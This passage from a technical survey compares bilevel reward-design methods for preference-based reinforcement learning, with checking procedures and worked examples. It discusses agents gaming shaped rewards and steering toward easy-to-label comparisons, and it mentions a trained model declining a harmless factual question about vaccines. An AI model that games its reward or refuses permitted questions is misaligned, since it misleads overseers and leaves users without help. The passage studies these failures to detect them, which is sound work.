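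The "true" labels were based on the frozen model's score, which was 5 minus a response's average cross-entropy per token, so text that the starting model finds predictable scored high. FPO with true labels may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Gauthier and colleagues don't report a comparison of the three trained models with the starting model, which would test this and also show whether ordinary training had made the model worse. Some of FPO's answers were also just cautious. For example, it declined to say whether any common vaccine permanently changes a person's DNA, a question that the model with ordinary training answered correctly. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 49% for all three models.

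### A checking procedure

None of these methods makes its outer objective trustworthy, so the designer needs evidence from outside the optimisation. The following procedure works for both bilevel methods and ordinary retraining.

1. Before training, reserve a set of prompts or starting states, along with enough of the judges' time to label behaviour on them. Don't use these labels to fit the reward model, to score the outer objective or to choose settings.
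2. At regular intervals, run the agent on the reserved prompts. Record the training reward, the outer score, and how often judges prefer the agent's behaviour to that of the starting policy. Plot all three against the KL divergence, or against training steps if there is no reference policy.
3. Ask judges to label the agent's newest behaviour, and include the outputs with the highest scores. Old comparisons test only whether the reward model still understands old behaviour, and an average can look healthy while the top-scoring outputs are bad.
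4. Each time the reward model is refitted, rescore the outputs that the policy produced just before. This is the quantity that lookahead FPO uses, and it requires no extra labels.
5. Freeze the final reward and train several fresh agents on it from the starting policy. Have judges compare them with the agent that came out of the bilevel loop.

The fresh agents matter because the original agent trained on a series of rewards. It may behave well because of an earlier reward, or badly because of a habit that training on the final reward alone would not have produced.

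| What the designer sees | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Training reward rises, while the outer score and the judges' win rate fall | The agent is gaming the shaped reward. The hypergradient should be correcting this, so check it |
| Training reward and outer score both rise, while the win rate stalls or falls | The outer objective has the same blind spot as the training reward, or the designer's optimiser has found a new one |
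| Preference likelihood improves on the agent's own pairs but worsens on a fixed set | The reward is steering the agent towards pairs that are easy to label |
| The reward model predicts old comparisons well and new ones badly | The agent has moved beyond the data |
| Scores of recent outputs fall at every refit and the policy's average recovers before the next | The policy is moving from one error to another, as in alignment collapse |
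| Fresh agents do worse than the original | The final reward does not teach the behaviour on its own |
| Fresh agents do better than the original | The original agent is stuck with habits from an earlier reward |

The loop at the start of this section belongs in the first row if the outer objective measures the goal, and in the second row if the outer objective is the model fitted to short clips. In the first case, the designer should check the gradient and let the agent train for longer. In the second, a better optimiser would only strengthen the loop, so the designer has to repair the outer objective, for instance by showing judges whole runs instead of clips.

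The checks need a fair number of labels. With 400 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of 8 points between two checkpoints is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. A second reward model can replace judges between checkpoints, but if it was trained on the same comparisons, it will probably share the first model's errors.

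Reserved labels also become less reliable as a check with repeated use. A designer who tries twenty rewards and keeps the one with the highest win rate on the reserved prompts is using those labels as another outer objective. Even if all twenty rewards were equally good, noise alone would make the winner look about 4.7 points better than it is. The designer should keep a separate set of prompts for the final comparison and use it only once.

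## Comparing the results with standard reward modelling

Standard reward modelling also adapts to the agent if the designer alternates between refitting the reward model and training the agent, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. A bilevel method has to outperform this alternating approach to justify its extra computation.

### Where the methods differ

For preference learning, the whole difference is one term. Write $\ell_x(A,B)$ for the log-likelihood of the judge's label on a pair of behaviours, and $P_x(A,B)$ for the probability that an agent trained on the reward $r_x$ produces that pair. Leaving out any regulariser, the hypergradient of PARL's objective is

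$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x\,\ell_x(A,B)\big]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_x(A,B)\,\nabla_x\log P_x(A,B)\big]}_{\text{influence}}$$

The alternating loop follows the direct part, and PARL adds the influence term. Chakraborty and colleagues say that existing methods also fail to take the expectation over the trained agent's behaviour, but they describe the loop as drawing its comparisons from the policy that has just finished training. The remaining difference is that many versions of the loop keep old comparisons alongside new ones.

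An ablation would show how much the influence term contributes. The designer would run the same program with and without it, using the same labels, computing time and random seeds for both versions.

### The published comparisons

Most of the experiments use PEBBLE as a baseline. PEBBLE is a version of the alternating loop in which the agent first explores without reward. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of the agent's stored experience. SURF extends PEBBLE with altered copies of the compared clips and with labels that the reward model predicts.

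The table covers three methods from earlier sections and a fourth, Meta-Reward-Net, which Liu, Bai and colleagues built on top of PEBBLE (*Meta-Reward-Net*, 2022). Walker and Cheetah are simulated robots that learn to walk or run, and Door Open and Button Press are tasks for a simulated arm.

| | PARL | PBRL | REBEL | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Walker, Door Open, Button Press | Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider, MsPacman | Walker and Cheetah tasks | Six arm tasks, three locomotion tasks |
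| Source of labels | True reward, with simulated human errors | True reward | True reward, with simulated human errors | True reward, always correct |
| Number of labels | Not given | 576, then 16 per round of reward learning | Not given | 100 to 10,000, depending on the task |
| Runs per task | 5 | Not given | 3 | 10 |
| Baselines | PEBBLE, SURF | Christiano and colleagues' loop | PEBBLE, SURF | PEBBLE, SURF, the 2017 loop with PPO |
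| Reported result | About 63% fewer samples at best | Higher scores on two games, similar on Seaquest | Higher returns than both baselines | Higher success rates and returns with few labels |
| Compute | Not given | Not given | Not given | One RTX 2080 Ti graphics card; no running times |

In all four sets of experiments, a program produced the labels by comparing true rewards. This makes the results easy to score but doesn't test how the methods handle the inconsistencies of real judges. The simulated errors in PARL and REBEL partly substitute for those inconsistencies.

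The 63% saving reported for PARL appears to refer to simulator steps, since Chakraborty and colleagues measure training progress in those steps and don't say how many labels they used. Saving steps matters most on physical hardware. At 20 steps per second, cutting a million steps by 63% would save almost nine hours of robot time. It would not necessarily reduce the time people spend judging behaviour, which is often scarcer than robot time.

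### Did the influence term cause the gains?

PARL's experiments include no ablation of the influence term. They also used first-order approximations of the hypergradient, so it is unclear how much of the term the program computed. Chakraborty and colleagues show images of the PARL agent opening a door after half a million steps while the PEBBLE agent gets stuck, and present this as a check against reward hacking. However, an agent that was learning more slowly would also look stuck at that point.

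REBEL comes closer to an ablation, because Chakraborty and colleagues added one term to the framework that PEBBLE uses. Setting the weight of that term to zero should give roughly the PEBBLE baseline. But that term doesn't estimate how the agent's behaviour would change, so we can't judge from REBEL's results whether the influence term helps.

Shen and colleagues compared PBRL with the alternating loop on the Atari games. PBRL did better on BeamRider and MsPacman. On Seaquest, its final score was similar, but its training was more stable. PBRL also trains its policy on a mixture of the preference objective and the fitted reward, which could help for reasons unrelated to the reward's influence on the agent.

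Shen and colleagues' experiment on random two-player games is a better test of influence, although it involves no preferences. The games had 100 states and five actions per player, and the leader chose its own policy instead of a reward. In the baseline, each player followed the gradient of its own return and ignored the other's response. Across ten games, both versions of PBRL earned the leader more than this baseline did. A further experiment, on designing bonuses for two competing players, compared PBRL with a meta-gradient method. PBRL did better, but both methods account for the players' responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the influence term.

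Yang and colleagues also tested SoBiRL on Atari games and simulated robots, and they report good results. They interpret the hypergradient as a combination of exploitation and exploration, but the results alone don't confirm this, because other parts of the method could have produced them.

### Meta-Reward-Net: tuning the reward through the critic

Meta-Reward-Net has a different kind of influence term. Like many learning algorithms, the soft actor-critic method used here trains a policy network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their Q-values. Liu and colleagues treat the critic's training as the inner problem. In the outer problem, they ask whether a critic trained on the current reward would predict the judges' choices.

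To get a prediction from the critic, they take the first state and action of each clip and put the two Q-values into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of total rewards. One update then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of stored experience and calculate its rewards with the current reward model.
2. Make a copy of the critic and train it on those rewards for one gradient step.
3. Measure how well the copy predicts the judges' labels, and differentiate this loss back through the gradient step to the reward model.
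4. Update the reward model, then train the real critic and the policy on the new rewards.

The method also fits the reward model to the comparisons in the usual way. Liu and colleagues say both losses are needed.

For a single transition $(s,a)$, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the reward parameters is

$$2\alpha\,\big(\nabla_{\hat\theta}L\big)^{\top}\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\;\nabla_x r_x(s,a)$$

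where $L$ is the copied critic's loss on the labels, $\hat\theta$ its parameters and $\alpha$ the critic's learning rate. The product of the first two gradients measures whether raising the critic's estimate for this transition would make its predictions worse. If so, the update lowers the transition's reward. This is unrolling with only one recorded step, so it misses effects that take longer to appear.

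The method compares stored clips that stay the same during each update, so a reward cannot score better by making the agent produce pairs that are easier to label. This avoids the main problem with PARL's objective.

However, a Q-value is an imperfect summary of a clip, because it estimates the return from the first action onward under the current policy, while the judge saw only what happened in the clip. Suppose two clips begin with the same state and action, and the robot then walks in one and falls in the other. The critic gives both the same value, so it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and the pair contributes nothing to the outer gradient. Liu and colleagues list a related limitation, that the method can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

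Meta-Reward-Net uses PEBBLE as its backbone, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the outer update. Meta-Reward-Net beat PEBBLE over ten runs per task, with the number of labels ranging from 100 for Walker, Cheetah, Button Press and Window Open to 10,000 for hammering a nail. In a separate test on Walker and Door Open, Liu and colleagues gave each method 100, 400, 1,000 or 2,000 labels and ran it five times. The gap between the methods' results narrowed as the number of labels grew.

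The Meta-Reward-Net paper attributes the method's gains to a more accurate critic, but the evidence for this is weak. The critic's mean squared error was 0.10 with Meta-Reward-Net and 0.12 with PEBBLE on Walker, and 0.48 and 0.52 on Door Open. Given the spread across ten runs, these differences are only about 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors.

### Tuning and missing baselines

Several of the bilevel methods also benefited from tuning that their baselines did not get. Shen and colleagues found PBRL very sensitive to the weight on its preference objective, and chose a weight that made the loss converge stably. The alternating loop has no such weight. Liu and colleagues set the interval between outer updates to between 1,000 and 10,000 steps depending on the task, while PEBBLE and SURF kept their published settings. At those intervals the outer updates probably add little computation, but a fair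 comparison would also have tuned the baselines for each task.

SURF was at a further disadvantage in the PARL experiments because Chakraborty and colleagues limited its use of altered clips and guessed labels. They considered this extra data an unfair advantage, but acknowledge that using more of it could improve SURF significantly. The limit is reasonable for studying the influence term, but a designer choosing between finished methods would use SURF without it.

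They also chose PEBBLE and SURF as baselines, saying that these outperformed all other existing methods. But Liu and colleagues had already reported better results with Meta-Reward-Net than with either baseline on all three of PARL's tasks. Neither PARL nor REBEL was compared with Meta-Reward-Net, so it isn't known which of the three works best.

Together, the experiments give moderate evidence that a bilevel method can learn faster from a small number of error-free labels, but little evidence that PARL's influence term is the reason.

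### The case for the standard method

A designer can fit a reward model without training an agent. With 60,000 comparisons and batches of 64, one pass through the data takes fewer than 1,000 gradient steps, so the designer can fit several models, compare them on held-out labels and discard the bad ones.

The designer can also inspect the reward model before anything trains on it, for example by reading the responses it scores highest or checking whether it favours longer ones. If the model predicts preferences well but the agent still behaves badly, the fault is probably in the agent's training or in behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. In a bilevel method, the reward, the agent and the data all change together, so a fault is harder to locate.

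Finally, a fitted reward model can be used to train several policies, pick the best of a number of responses and filter training data. But a reward tuned to one agent may suit another badly. In the two-action example from the background section, the best bonus for an agent with a temperature of 0.5 was 2.03. Offering that bonus to an agent with a temperature of 0.1 gives the designer 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the best bonus for that agent.

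Bilevel training can also aim for a reusable reward model if it covers enough tasks. In each round, *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) draws a task at random, starts a policy from its fine-tuned parameters and trains it for a fixed number of steps as part of the reward model's update. The reward model then stays fixed while new policies train on it for tasks with different data. This requires comparisons from many tasks, which a designer with a single application may not have.

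### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy can be checked before training, but it doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to very slow training. This happens when the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, which makes the policy gradient close to zero. A less accurate model with more varied scores can then produce faster improvement. They also showed that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

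We constructed an example to show how large the effect can be. A policy gives a poor answer with probability 0.50, an adequate one with probability 0.49 and an excellent one with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The policy has one adjustable logit per answer, and we train it by exact gradient steps without a KL penalty.

| | Scores for poor, adequate, excellent | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores | Initial rise in true reward |
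|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.010 | 0.0015 |
| Less accurate model | 0, 1, 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.249 | 0.1226 |

The less accurate model raises the true reward about 83 times faster at first. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 5 makes the two models' variances about equal, but training with the accurate model is still about 17 times slower, because most of its variance comes from an answer that the policy rarely gives. With unlimited training, the accurate model would give the better result, since it leads to the excellent answer rather than the adequate one reached with the other model.

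These results support the central idea of bilevel design, that a designer should choose a reward by its effect on the learner, but they don't show that a hypergradient is the best way to do so. An implicit hypergradient would not detect the problem, because it depends only on the fully trained agent. A simpler check, which needs no labels, is to sample several responses to each prompt from the policy and measure how much their scores vary. The designer can then train briefly on the two or three most promising reward models and compare the results.

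### Reward modelling in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, developers have made more use of rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with rules that verified answers to mathematics and coding problems, and avoided learned reward models in that stage because of reward hacking. Learned models remain useful for open-ended tasks, and their training sets have grown. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models (2025), which have up to 8 billion parameters, were trained on 26 million comparisons. Tests have also become harder, and models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 (2025) than on the original benchmark. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues showed how slowly extra comparisons raise the achievable reward, and Gauthier and colleagues studied errors that keep returning despite retraining. The growth of checkable tasks is the most useful of these developments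 for bilevel designers, because a reliable checker can serve as the outer objective. But if the agent already passes the check fairly often, it is simpler to train on the check directly.

### Choosing a method

The evidence favours starting with the standard method and adding a bilevel one only for a specific reason. A designer can decide as follows:

1. Find out who trains the agent. If it is another organisation, the designer can add incentives but can't replace the agent's reward. A reward model may help the designer judge the results, but the choice of incentive is a bilevel problem.
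2. If the agent is the designer's own, run the alternating loop first and apply the checks from the previous section. If the agent does well enough, stop there.
3. Look for an outer objective that is more trustworthy than the reward model, such as a sensor, a program that checks answers or ratings from judges. Without one, improve the labels and keep retraining, because a hypergradient would pursue the same errors.
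4. Compare the price of more labels with the price of building and tuning a bilevel method. If doubling the number of comparisons is affordable, try that first.
5. Count the reward parameters and the retraining runs that the budget allows. With a handful of parameters and cheap retraining, change them one at a time and compare the results. With many parameters, choose a hypergradient method that fits the available access, and check its sign by retraining on two slightly different rewards.

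### A robot arm with 500 comparisons

Suppose an engineer training a simulated arm to open doors has 500 comparisons. The engineer could reserve 100 for checking and use the other 400 in eight rounds of the alternating loop. If the reward model predicts 80% of the reserved labels correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to choose between similar models.

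Collecting another 500 comparisons at 20 seconds each would take less than three hours, which is probably less time than implementing and tuning a hypergradient. If each comparison needs a scarce expert, Meta-Reward-Net is the most reasonable bilevel method to try. It runs on a single graphics card, and 500 labels is within the range Liu and colleagues tested, although the method's advantage was already shrinking there. The engineer should run it with and without the outer update, using at least five seeds for each.

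A sensor that detects an open door would change the decision, because it provides a trusted outer objective. The engineer could then add the fitted reward model to the sensor's reward as a shaping term and learn a single weight for it. To learn the weight, the engineer would train agents with two different weights and compare how often they open the door. If the reward model had learned something misleading from the human comparisons, the best weight would be near zero or negative.

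### A chat model

The developer of a chat model controls its training, but retraining takes a lot of computation and human judgement is the only general measure of quality. Standard reward modelling with regular retraining on pooled comparisons is the sensible default. For mathematics and code, the developer can use a program that checks the answers.

A bilevel calculation is still useful for a few settings. Suppose the training reward is a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, safety and brevity. From the covariance formula for language models, the derivative of average human rating with respect to the weight on score $r_k$ is

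$$\frac{dF}{dw_k}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(u,\,r_k\big)$$

where $u$ is the human rating and the covariance is between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The developer can estimate it by sampling two responses to each prompt from the trained model and averaging

$$\frac{(u_1-u_2)\,(r_{k,1}-r_{k,2})}{2\beta}$$

This uses ratings instead of comparisons, but it doesn't require retraining. With 200 prompts, a correlation between the two differences has a standard error of about 0.07. If the brevity score correlated at −0.2 with human ratings, the developer would have good reason to lower its weight. The formula assumes that the model has reached its best response to the current reward, so the developer should confirm the change with one retraining run before adopting it.

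### An independent firm's agent

Suppose a company pays a bonus whenever another firm's software agent chooses a slower but safer delivery route. A reward model could estimate how much the company values the safer route, but not how the agent would respond to a bonus. The company also can't use PARL, PBRL or Meta-Reward-Net, because it doesn't train the agent.

With only one bonus to choose, the company can experiment. If the agent's choices follow a softmax, the company can observe them at two bonuses and predict them at any other. Suppose the agent responds like the one in the two-action example, and the company pays only when the agent takes the safer route. If the company values that choice at 1, the best bonus is again about 0.36. But this bonus raises the company's net gain only from 0.12 to 0.14, which may not cover the cost of administering the scheme. If the company values the choice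 at 3, the best bonus is about 1.40 and raises the net gain from 0.36 to 1.10.

The company should test the predicted bonus before committing to it, because two observations can't show whether the softmax assumption holds. It should also wait for the agent to finish adapting after each change. If the firm knows its agent's behaviour will determine the next offer, it may hold out for a larger bonus. Fixing the bonus for a long period after a short trial would give the firm fewer chances to do this, though it could still behave strategically during the trial.
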